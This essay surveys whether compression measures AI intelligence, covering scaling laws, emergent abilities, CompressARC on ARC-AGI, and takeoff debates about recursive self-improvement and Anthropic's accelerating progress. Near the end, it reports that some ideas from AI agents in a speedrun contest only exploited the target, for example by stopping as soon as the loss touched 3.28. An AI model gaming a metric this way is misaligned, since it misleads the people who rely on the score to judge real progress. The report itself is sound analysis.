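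Their evidence for the curve is suggestive but not conclusive. They report a typical error of 0.115 for the straight line and 0.057 for the curve. But one fit predicts the score and the other its logarithm, so the errors don't seem to be in the same units. The correlation doesn't show that the curve is better either, since Huang and colleagues found one of about −0.95 for coding with a straight line. The fit was also worse for individual tasks than for the average, and poor for SQL, a language for querying databases. Still, extending the straight line far beyond the models that Huang and colleagues tested would be unwise.

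### Adding cost, internal structure and tools

Large models usually compress better than small ones but need more computation, so *Information Capacity* (2025) measures a model's compression relative to the computation it uses. Models of different sizes from the same series get similar scores, which makes the measure useful for comparing one developer's methods with another's.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) looks at compression inside the model. A model discards much of the detail in its input and keeps what helps it to predict, so its internal representation is a lossy compression of the text. Across six model families, models closer to the theoretical optimum for this kind of compression did better on six benchmarks. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggled to compress much in the later stages of training. These results support a link between compression and ability, but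 the compression here produces a compact internal representation rather than a small file.

A bare model's loss doesn't reflect the tools that many AI systems now use. In *Agentic System as Compressor*, Qin and Zhang (2026) measure how many extra bits the whole system needs to reproduce a correct answer with a fixed amount of computing. Suppose a model alone gives the right answer a probability of 1/64, and a search tool raises this to 1/2. The answer then takes 1 bit instead of 6, so the tool saves 5 bits. Qin and Zhang found savings in all five of their experiments, which included tests on chess moves, protein sequences and questions answered with the help of retrieved documents. The experiments were small and do not show whether the measure would predict success on long, realistic tasks.

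### Solving puzzles by compressing them

All these studies used models trained on huge amounts of text. A stricter test of the theory is whether compression can produce intelligent behavior with almost no data. In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) tried this on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid.

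The idea of compressing these puzzles is older. *First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) used a special language for describing grids. In one example, finding the right rule lengthened the model from 18 to 127 bits but cut the total description from 12,377 to 1,839 bits. The output grids needed no further bits, because the rule and the input grids determined them completely. The difficulty is searching through all the possible descriptions.

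Liao and Gu's program, CompressARC, replaces that search with the training of a small neural network. For each puzzle, it starts with a new network that has 76,000 random parameters and works as follows:

1. The network takes a block of numbers as input and outputs a probability for each color in each cell of every grid, including the missing answer.
2. The program adds up the bits needed to specify the input numbers and the bits needed to encode the known grids with the network's probabilities. The missing answer adds nothing to the total.
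3. It adjusts the input numbers and the parameters slightly to reduce this total, and repeats the process 2,000 times.
4. It reads the answer from the network's output for the missing grid.

The input numbers start out close to random noise, which takes no bits to specify. A number takes more bits the more precisely the program fixes it and the further the program moves it from zero. For instance, fixing a number near 2 with a typical spread of 0.1 takes about 5.5 bits. The program therefore keeps information in the input only if doing so saves more bits in describing the grids than it uses.

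In a puzzle that Liao and Gu call "Color the Boxes", light-blue lines divide a grid into nine boxes. The solver must color the middle box magenta, leave the corners black, and give each of the four side boxes its own color, such as red for the top and blue for the bottom. CompressARC's answer developed like this.

| Training steps | What the answer grid looked like |
|---|---|
| 50 | Light-blue lines in the right places, with no pattern elsewhere |
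| 150 | Neighboring cells mostly had similar colors |
| 200 | Larger patches of color stopped at the lines, and black appeared in the corners |
| 350 | The side boxes had the right colors, but with untidy edges and an uncertain middle |
| 1,500 | Correct, except for occasional mistakes that the program filtered out |

By the end, only four of the 18 parts of the input still contained information. Two recorded the positions of the light-blue lines, and another recorded which color went with which direction. That is close to how a person would explain the rule. But Liao and Gu call this a lucky run. In some others, one of the four parts lost its information, and the program then usually failed to find the answer.

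CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses allowed for each. An ordinary network that also trained only on the puzzle it had to solve got 0.75%. CompressARC took about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single home GPU. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it won third place in that contest's paper award.

Minimizing description length may not explain the whole difference, because the networks also had different designs. Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge about such puzzles into theirs. It treats all colors alike, does the same for rotations and mirror images, and has built-in operations for shifting patterns and extending them in a line. They used the training puzzles to work out this design, though the program never trains on them. Baum would probably have called these built-in features innate biases.

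The total the program minimizes also leaves out the network's parameters, on the grounds that they take up a fixed amount of space. Stored at 16 bits each, they would need about 1.2 million bits, whereas eight uncompressed 20-by-20 grids in ten colors need only about 11,000. So CompressARC doesn't produce a short description of the puzzle in the strict sense, and this way of counting would break the Hutter Prize's rules.

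Its score is low by current standards. In 2024, a search through hand-written rules, with no training, solved 40% of a different set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's o3, which had learned from internet-scale data, reached 87.5% that year. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, o3 scored only 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2*. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Compression without pretraining can solve some puzzles that seem to require reasoning, but the large gains have come from systems with far more data and computing power.

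### Chollet's objection

Chollet once believed that thinking is compression, but came to see compression as only one tool used in thinking. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that the shortest program that would have worked in the past leaves out information that wasn't needed then but may be needed later, so a program prepared for an uncertain future has to be longer.

He gives an example with points on a line. The point at −0.75 is labeled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labeled "true". A very short rule, "true if the number is above zero", fits both. The next point, at −0.1, is labeled "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15.

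Chollet also imagines a 10-year-old who has learned only the simplest behavior that would have earned the most candy so far. That child would be badly prepared for adult life. Real children play and learn things that have no immediate use but may matter later.

To measure this, Chollet takes the shortest program that handled the training situations perfectly and asks how much one would have to add to turn it into a program that copes with the new ones. If the second program is 100 bits long and 60 of those bits are missing from the first, the task has a "generalization difficulty" of 60%. Chollet then defines intelligence as, roughly,

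skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over many tasks. The definition rewards systems that learn difficult things from little information. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) objects that these quantities depend on the choice of machine for measuring program length, which is also a weakness of Legg and Hutter's score.

A defender of the compression view can reply that Chollet's criticism doesn't apply to lossless compression, which keeps all the data. His 10-year-old has compressed a pattern of behavior. A child who could reproduce everything they had ever seen and heard would still have the parts that seemed useless.

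Solomonoff's predictor also doesn't rely only on the shortest program. Suppose the only candidate rules in Chollet's example are "above zero" and "above −0.3", and the second takes three more bits to describe. Both fit the first two points, so they are weighted 8 to 1, and the predictor gives "true" a probability of 1/9 for the point at −0.1. The correct label, "true", therefore takes 3.2 bits to encode. This penalty occurs only once, because the point rules out the first rule and the predictor uses the second from then on.

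This is a good answer for an ideal predictor. A real system can't keep every possible explanation in reserve, and it also faces AIXI's problems with exploration and mistakes it can't undo.

The experiments on language models also partly answer Chollet's objection, because they measure compression of text that the models have not seen. But new text can still be very familiar in style. Greene had the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 compress a papal encyclical published in May 2026, a year after the model came out. The model compressed it to 0.56 bits per byte, about a fifth of the size gzip achieved. It compressed James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is written in a partly invented language, to 1.87 bits per byte, about half the size gzip achieved. The model's advantage was much smaller when the language was strange, even though the novel dates from 1939 and could easily have been in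 its training data.

Compression scores also don't account for how much text a model learned from, whichever test text is used. Huang and colleagues compare finished models, so two that compress equally well get the same score even if one learned from a billion words and the other from a trillion. Chollet's formula would rate the first one higher. Prequential coding comes closer to Chollet's measure because it favors systems that learn quickly. By Chollet's standard, CompressARC might even rank above models that solve four times as many puzzles, although the knowledge Liao and Gu built into it would count against it.

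## Smooth loss curves and sudden abilities, 2020 to 2025

Comparing finished models shows how compression relates to ability, but forecasting progress also requires knowing how fast compression improves as developers spend more. Researchers have had formulas for this since 2020, in which loss falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. People have used the same curves to argue for both a slow and a fast takeoff. They mostly agree about the loss but disagree about how much ability each further drop will bring.

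### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When computing power *C* was the limit and they divided it well between model size and data, the loss followed

L = (C<sub>c</sub>/C)<sup>0.050</sup>,

where C<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Ten times the computing power lowers this loss by 11%. Halving it takes 2<sup>20</sup> times the computing power, or about a million.

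Under this formula, the loss keeps falling toward zero, but the loss on real text can't fall below the text's entropy. Kaplan and colleagues knew this, and calculated that their formulas would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, where the predicted loss would fall below what the amount of data allowed. They guessed that the loss at that point, about 1.7 nats per token, might be close to the entropy of the text.

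Later researchers gave the irreducible part its own term. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and used the formula

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. They concluded that developers should increase model size and data equally. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra computing power on larger models, a mistake that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to extrapolating from the early part of training. To test the new advice, Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla with as much computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

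The numbers in Hoffmann's formula also needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart. They found that the formula fitted them badly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their version, from the research group Epoch AI, is

L = 1.82 + 482/N<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085/D<sup>0.366</sup>.

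If model size and data grow in the best proportion, the reducible loss (the part above 1.82) is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.18. Halving it takes about 50 times the computing power. Kaplan's figure of a million times was for halving the whole loss, which is impossible under this formula for a model as good as Chinchilla.

In the next table, each row uses 100 times the computing power of the row above, and the 70-billion-parameter row is Chinchilla.

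| Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 14 billion | 0.81 | 2.63 | 13.8 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.36 | 2.17 | 8.8 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.16 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.07 | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.03 | 1.85 | 6.3 |

The bottom rows extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The floor is also uncertain. If it were 1.69, as Hoffmann estimated, Chinchilla's reducible loss would be 0.23 instead of 0.16.

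*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such formulas as local descriptions of data, not universal laws. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) says the clear results cover only model size, the amount of data from a fixed source, and loss on similar text. Since GPT-3, the industry has also used "scaling" to mean better data, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which these formulas don't cover.

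### The case for a slow takeoff

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their power laws imply "diminishing returns with increasing scale". In the table, successive hundredfold increases in computing power lower the loss by 0.45, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04 nats. If ability rises in step with falling loss, each improvement will take far more computing power than the last, and developers should be able to predict large advances by extending the curve.

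Paul Christiano argued in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky that AI progress was predictable. He thought GPT-3 fitted his view better than Yudkowsky's because it continued existing trends. He was also willing to extrapolate trends in benchmark scores and revenue. Another participant had charted results on an old collection of news text and found GPT-3 only one or two years ahead of the trend. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew how the smooth trends related to the milestones that mattered.

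Progress can be both predictable and fast, because a smooth curve can be steep. Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale used to measure them, as it did with Hutter's chess scores. Each hundredfold increase in the table removes 56% of the remaining reducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could represent a large gain in quality. They also warned that "smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements", just as one can't tell from steady economic growth which technologies produced it.

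### Gwern's argument about the last bits

Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* used the same curves to argue that large gains in intelligence were still to come. It also outlined what a model learns as its loss falls.

| Bits per character | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Guess at random |
| 5 | Match the frequencies of letters and spaces |
| 3 to 4 | Spell words and use punctuation |
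| Just under 3 | Predict which words occur near each other |
| 2 | Write sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | Predict as well as a person, by Gwern's estimate |

Learning letter frequencies saves three bits per character, but more impressive skills save very little. Gwern's example is a 73-character sentence in which a woman named Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that has to guess between "he" and "she" needs one extra bit, or 0.014 bits per character. Remembering whether someone who was mentioned ten sentences ago is dead saves less than a thousandth of a bit.

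His argument has three premises:

1. Any knowledge or reasoning that helps to predict text lowers the loss of a model that acquires it.
2. Models learn the easy patterns first, so near the human level most of the remaining errors are failures of reasoning and understanding.
3. Loss will keep falling towards the human level as models grow.

He concludes that the last few bits are the most valuable, because they require the most intelligence.

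The first premise is hard to dispute, but the second is only partly right. Many of the remaining errors involve names, dates and arbitrary word choices, which a model can't work out by reasoning. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, models learn the most frequently useful skills first, and those aren't necessarily the shallowest. Gwern had similar doubts, writing that a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or might need more text than exists.

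For the third premise, Gwern relied on GPT-3, which he said had halved GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to 1.73. But the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so the drop was only about a quarter. This correction helps his argument in one way, since it means a smaller drop came with a striking new ability, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. *larger language models may disappoint you* objects that enthusiasts usually relied on this comparison alone to argue that the next increase in size would make models much smarter. That was a fair criticism at the time, though later models have provided many more examples.

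Human-level loss also turned out to be a poor sign of human-level ability. In Greene's test, Qwen3 compressed the papal encyclical to fewer bits per character than Gwern estimated for people, though the comparison is rough because the texts differ. A model can match a person's average loss by being better at spelling and facts, even if it is worse at reasoning.

The last bits may be the most valuable, but they also take the most computing power to learn. In the scaling table, each hundredfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by less than half as much as the previous one. A nat would have to become about 2.3 times as valuable each time to keep ability rising at a constant rate. Gwern gives a good reason to think the value rises, but no estimate of how fast, so his argument is consistent with both an acceleration and a slowdown. He admitted that he didn't know what larger models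 would learn and knew of nobody who did.

### Yudkowsky's argument about predictors

Mahoney's ideal predictor would answer questions only as well as people do. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky argued that predicting people still takes more intelligence than being one.

Predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a model that reads 8,633 has to factor it to predict what comes next. With very large primes, factoring is much harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist can write up an experiment's results after seeing them, while a model has to anticipate them. Someone might also spend an hour on a verse that the model must predict word by word, with limited computation for each word.

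If predicting text can take more ability than writing it, and training rewards every improvement in prediction, then training continues to reward greater capability beyond the human level. A perfect predictor would then have to be more capable than the people who wrote the text.

This reasoning is sound for a perfect predictor, but it implies little about real ones. Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT models obviously wouldn't factor very large numbers. People who replied to the essay pointed out that we can't tell from the lowest possible loss on a task what a particular system will achieve, and that practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of π, leaves room for superhuman performance.

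The reward can also be tiny, because so little text depends on factoring large numbers. Training would probably improve many more common skills first.

The argument defeats one reason for expecting a slow takeoff, that models trained on human writing must level off at human ability. But we can't infer from it whether passing that level would take a month or 20 years. A 2024 reply observed that the question of whether models would level off there was becoming less relevant anyway, because developers no longer trained them only to predict human text.

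### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which small models failed at a task and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The smaller versions of GPT-3 could do almost no three-digit addition and subtraction, but the version with 13 billion parameters could do some. Four- and five-digit problems required the version with 175 billion parameters.

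Their best example is a test called Word in Context, in which a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected a flaw in the model's design or training objective. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the redesign they had suggested. A version of PaLM trained with about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations had also failed, so the difference was that the successful version used roughly ten times as much computing.

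Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score answers. An addition problem usually counts as wrong if any digit is wrong. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), when Schaeffer and his colleagues measured the share of digits that were correct, scores improved gradually as models got larger.

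A simple calculation shows how scoring can produce a jump. A model with a loss of ℓ nats on a step gets that step right with probability e<sup>−ℓ</sup>. If a task has *n* independent steps and all must be right, the model succeeds with probability e<sup>−nℓ</sup>. Here the loss falls by 0.10 each time.

| Loss per step | Success with 1 step | Success with 10 steps | Success with 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
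| 0.41 | 66% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.31 | 73% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.21 | 81% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 33% | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

On one-step tasks, success rises slowly. On 100-step tasks, the model looks useless until the last row, where it completes more than a third of them. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the jump would still matter to anyone who needs the whole task done. For example, a program with one serious error in 100 lines may not run at all.

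The jump would look different on a chart of computing power, because equal drops in loss require unequal amounts of it. Suppose the loss per step is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.18, with no floor. The first drop in the table then requires multiplying computing power by about 5, and the last by about 700,000. Raising success from 1% to 50% takes about 40,000 times as much computing power, however many steps the task has. Extra steps would delay success but not make it arrive more suddenly. So multi-step scoring, combined with the usual power law, does not by itself imply a fast takeoff. But the loss on a particular skill may fall much faster than the average, and then the jump would also be quick.

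Scoring can't explain every sudden gain. Word in Context needs only one answer, so there is no series of steps whose probabilities multiply. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six tasks the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But they also noted that the lack of partial credit doesn't explain sudden gains on multiple-choice tests.

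### Plotting ability against loss

Much of this dispute concerns charts with model size or computing power on the horizontal axis. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) put loss on that axis instead. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained on a lot of text or larger ones trained on less.

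On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which covered academic knowledge and mathematical word problems in both languages, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then climbed gradually. In symbols, the score above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise,

where η is the threshold and *f* rises as the loss *L* falls.

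Du and colleagues checked whether the threshold came from all-or-nothing scoring. On the two academic tests, they measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer, and it stayed at chance above the same threshold. Another measure, the Brier score, improved earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all four options, so lower is better. A model that always gives option A 100% gets an average of 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, though neither is better than chance at identifying the correct answer. The score did not fall below 0.75 during the early improvement, so the models could have achieved it just by spreading their probabilities more evenly across the options.

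This is good evidence that some thresholds are real, at least for these tests. But Du and colleagues found that performance only begins to improve at the threshold. The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and their way of splitting it into tokens, and they warn that larger models may not bring new thresholds.

Thresholds are still hard to forecast because the flat part of the curve doesn't show where it will end. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) contrasts the well-established laws for loss with the much less conclusive research on specific abilities. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to give smaller models extra training on a task. This shifts the point at which the ability appears, and researchers can use the shift to estimate where the ability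 will appear without the extra training.

### Luck in training

More recent experiments suggest that the timing also depends on chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each size that differed in their random starting parameters. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the copies of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. The copies that succeeded learned it at different times, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

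In a single copy of the model, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions. The task needed only one token and the measure was continuous, so neither multiple steps nor all-or-nothing scoring can explain the jump.

Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that control which earlier tokens affect a prediction. They copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the version of the model saved just before it, which restored most of the missing ability. In the repetition task, some heads had learned to find the previous token and others to copy what had followed it earlier, and the model needed both.

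An ability can appear suddenly in each model even though the average over many models improves smoothly. These models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were much simpler than research or programming. If the same is true of important abilities in large models, two training runs with almost the same loss could differ in what they can do, and a developer that trains only one large model would have trouble telling a reliable trend from luck.

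None of these experiments covers the heavy use of reinforcement learning after pretraining, which became common with the reasoning models of 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up around then on three of four measures of ability, mostly in mathematics and programming.

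## AI systems used to improve compression, 2024 to 2026

Most predictions of a fast takeoff rely on a feedback loop in which better models make it easier to build still better ones. The scaling laws don't cover this loop, but researchers have been able to measure parts of it since 2024, because AI agents now do some of the work of finding ways to reach a given loss with less compute.

### Returns to research

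Economists often describe the loop with a number called r. Each time total research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles r times. Doubling efficiency halves the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling the efficiency of their algorithms also doubles the speed of research. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/2</sup>, or 1.41, times as much work as the one before. The work goes twice as fast, so each doubling takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, so at twice the speed it takes twice as long. Here are the times in months if the first doubling takes a year.

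| Doubling of efficiency | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 96 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 192 | 12 | 3 |
| All five | 372 | 60 | 34 |

If r is 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, much as in Solomonoff's growth model. If r is 0.5, progress never stops, but the first five doublings would take 31 years.

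Real AI systems do only part of the research, so r alone doesn't determine whether progress accelerates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) multiply r by how strongly research effort responds to better AI and by how strongly AI's abilities respond to more efficient algorithms. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips.

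Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They estimate that the product exceeds 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which is about 60% of what the loop would need. The researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

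### Experiments and other bottlenecks

Research can speed up less than the researchers do, contrary to the simple model, because people have to test new training methods and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double their speed. It might do better by choosing experiments more carefully and needing fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well labor can replace experiments in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

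Progress could also come in a spurt and then stall. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage 100 times more efficient cuts the total by just under half, and further work on it saves almost nothing. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

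The model also leaves out the extra revenue that better AI brings in. That revenue pays for more chips and data, so the complete loop could be stronger than the research loop alone. In a 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the economists wrote that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

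### The falling cost of a given loss

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r, but researchers disagree about how fast efficiency has grown.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and produced the standard estimate, that the computing power needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year. They also estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible. They changed well-known features of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much computing power it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the features changed the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to Transformers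 from LSTMs, an older kind of network, reduced it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

Much of the missing gain appeared only in larger models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the computing power that developers used in 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes, the switch to Transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and data.

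Some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may have come from growth in computing power, which made a few earlier inventions more valuable. This weakens the case for an intelligence explosion on a fixed number of chips, because past gains in efficiency may have depended on adding chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also list two estimates that cover the whole training process, one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and one by Ho (2026). The last column of the next table shows what r would be if research effort tripled every year. That roughly matches their figures for annual growth in leading developers' staff (two- to threefold) and in chips (about 3.3-fold).

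| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole training process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho | Whole training process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The results fall on both sides of 1, so these data can't tell us whether fully automated research would accelerate or fade.

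The estimates for the whole process are higher partly because they include progress that doesn't lower the loss, such as better reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that algorithms for practical tasks were improving about 4.5-fold a year, while progress on loss had fallen somewhat below threefold a year as developers focused on other things. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have thought algorithmic progress was slowing.

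### Contests scored by loss

Contests with a fixed goal make it easier to compare what AI agents and people contribute. The best documented is the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as quickly as possible. They may change almost anything about the training method.

The record fell from 45 minutes to about 3 minutes by January 2025. It then stayed near 3 minutes until July, according to a post quoted in Metacritic Capital's *Recursive self-improvement*. By March 2026 it was down to 86 seconds.

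The early gains were cheap because contestants could borrow ideas from published research. Cutting the time by 1% appears to have taken about $200 worth of labor at first and about $2,500 from early 2025. The cost hardly rose after that, even as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. These figures are rough because they rely on interviews with two contestants and an AI model's estimates for the rest.

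The estimate of r from this contest depends on how much earlier research one counts. From early 2025 to April 2026, total effort rose from about $50,000 to $250,000 and the training time fell by 57%. That is 2.3 doublings of effort for 1.2 doublings of speed, so r is about 0.5, which suggests that progress will fade. These totals exclude the work behind the ideas that contestants borrowed. If that work was worth another $500,000, total effort rose by only 0.45 doublings and r is 2.7, which suggests that progress will explode.

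AI agents shared credit with human partners for four of the first 77 records. One agent found that the training program had been ignoring a setting for months, which people had missed. None of the four records involved a deep new idea, but most human entries from the same period didn't either.

In July 2026, six AI models tried to beat one of the March records without human help. Each could spend up to $10,000 on running costs and experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when the researchers repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, which is what one or two typical human entries achieve.

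Returns on spending diminished quickly for both models. Opus 4.8 was more cost-effective than human labor up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300, but beyond that people would have achieved more for the same money. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, though most were small adjustments to settings. Some of the remaining 30% only exploited the target, for instance by stopping as soon as the loss touched 3.28. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

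Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a similar loop called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures its bits per byte on held-out text. The agent keeps the change if that number falls, discards it otherwise, and tries again. Karpathy left an agent running for about two days on a model that he had already tuned by hand. It found about 20 improvements, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

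OpenAI's Parameter Golf, which also began in March 2026, is closer to the Hutter Prize. The model and its code must fit into 16 megabytes, and training may take at most ten minutes on eight H100s. The score is again bits per byte on held-out web text. Both contests rule out huge models, but Parameter Golf allows GPUs and training on far more than a gigabyte of text, so Transformers can compete.

### From small models to large ones

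All three contests use models far smaller than the ones companies sell, so their results matter for takeoff only if they carry over to larger models, as some do. The speedrun produced Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were later trained with it. Karpathy found that his agent's improvements to a 12-layer model also worked on one with 24 layers.

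Gundlach and colleagues provide more systematic evidence. They compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and the modern one's advantage was about the same at every size they tested. This suggests that such improvements carry over well to larger models, although the largest Transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters.

A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with computing power, so a researcher who tested both only on tiny networks would have underestimated it. This suggests that the most important inventions may be the hardest to recognize on small models. An agent that searches with five-minute training runs could miss the next invention of this kind. It would need larger experiments, which cost more and take longer however fast the agent itself runs.

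### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how much AI speeds up research at a leading developer requires the developer's own data. Anthropic invited METR to examine some of its data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

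METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
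|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

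METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). New training methods can also speed up progress without help from AI, as Epoch AI found when reasoning models arrived.

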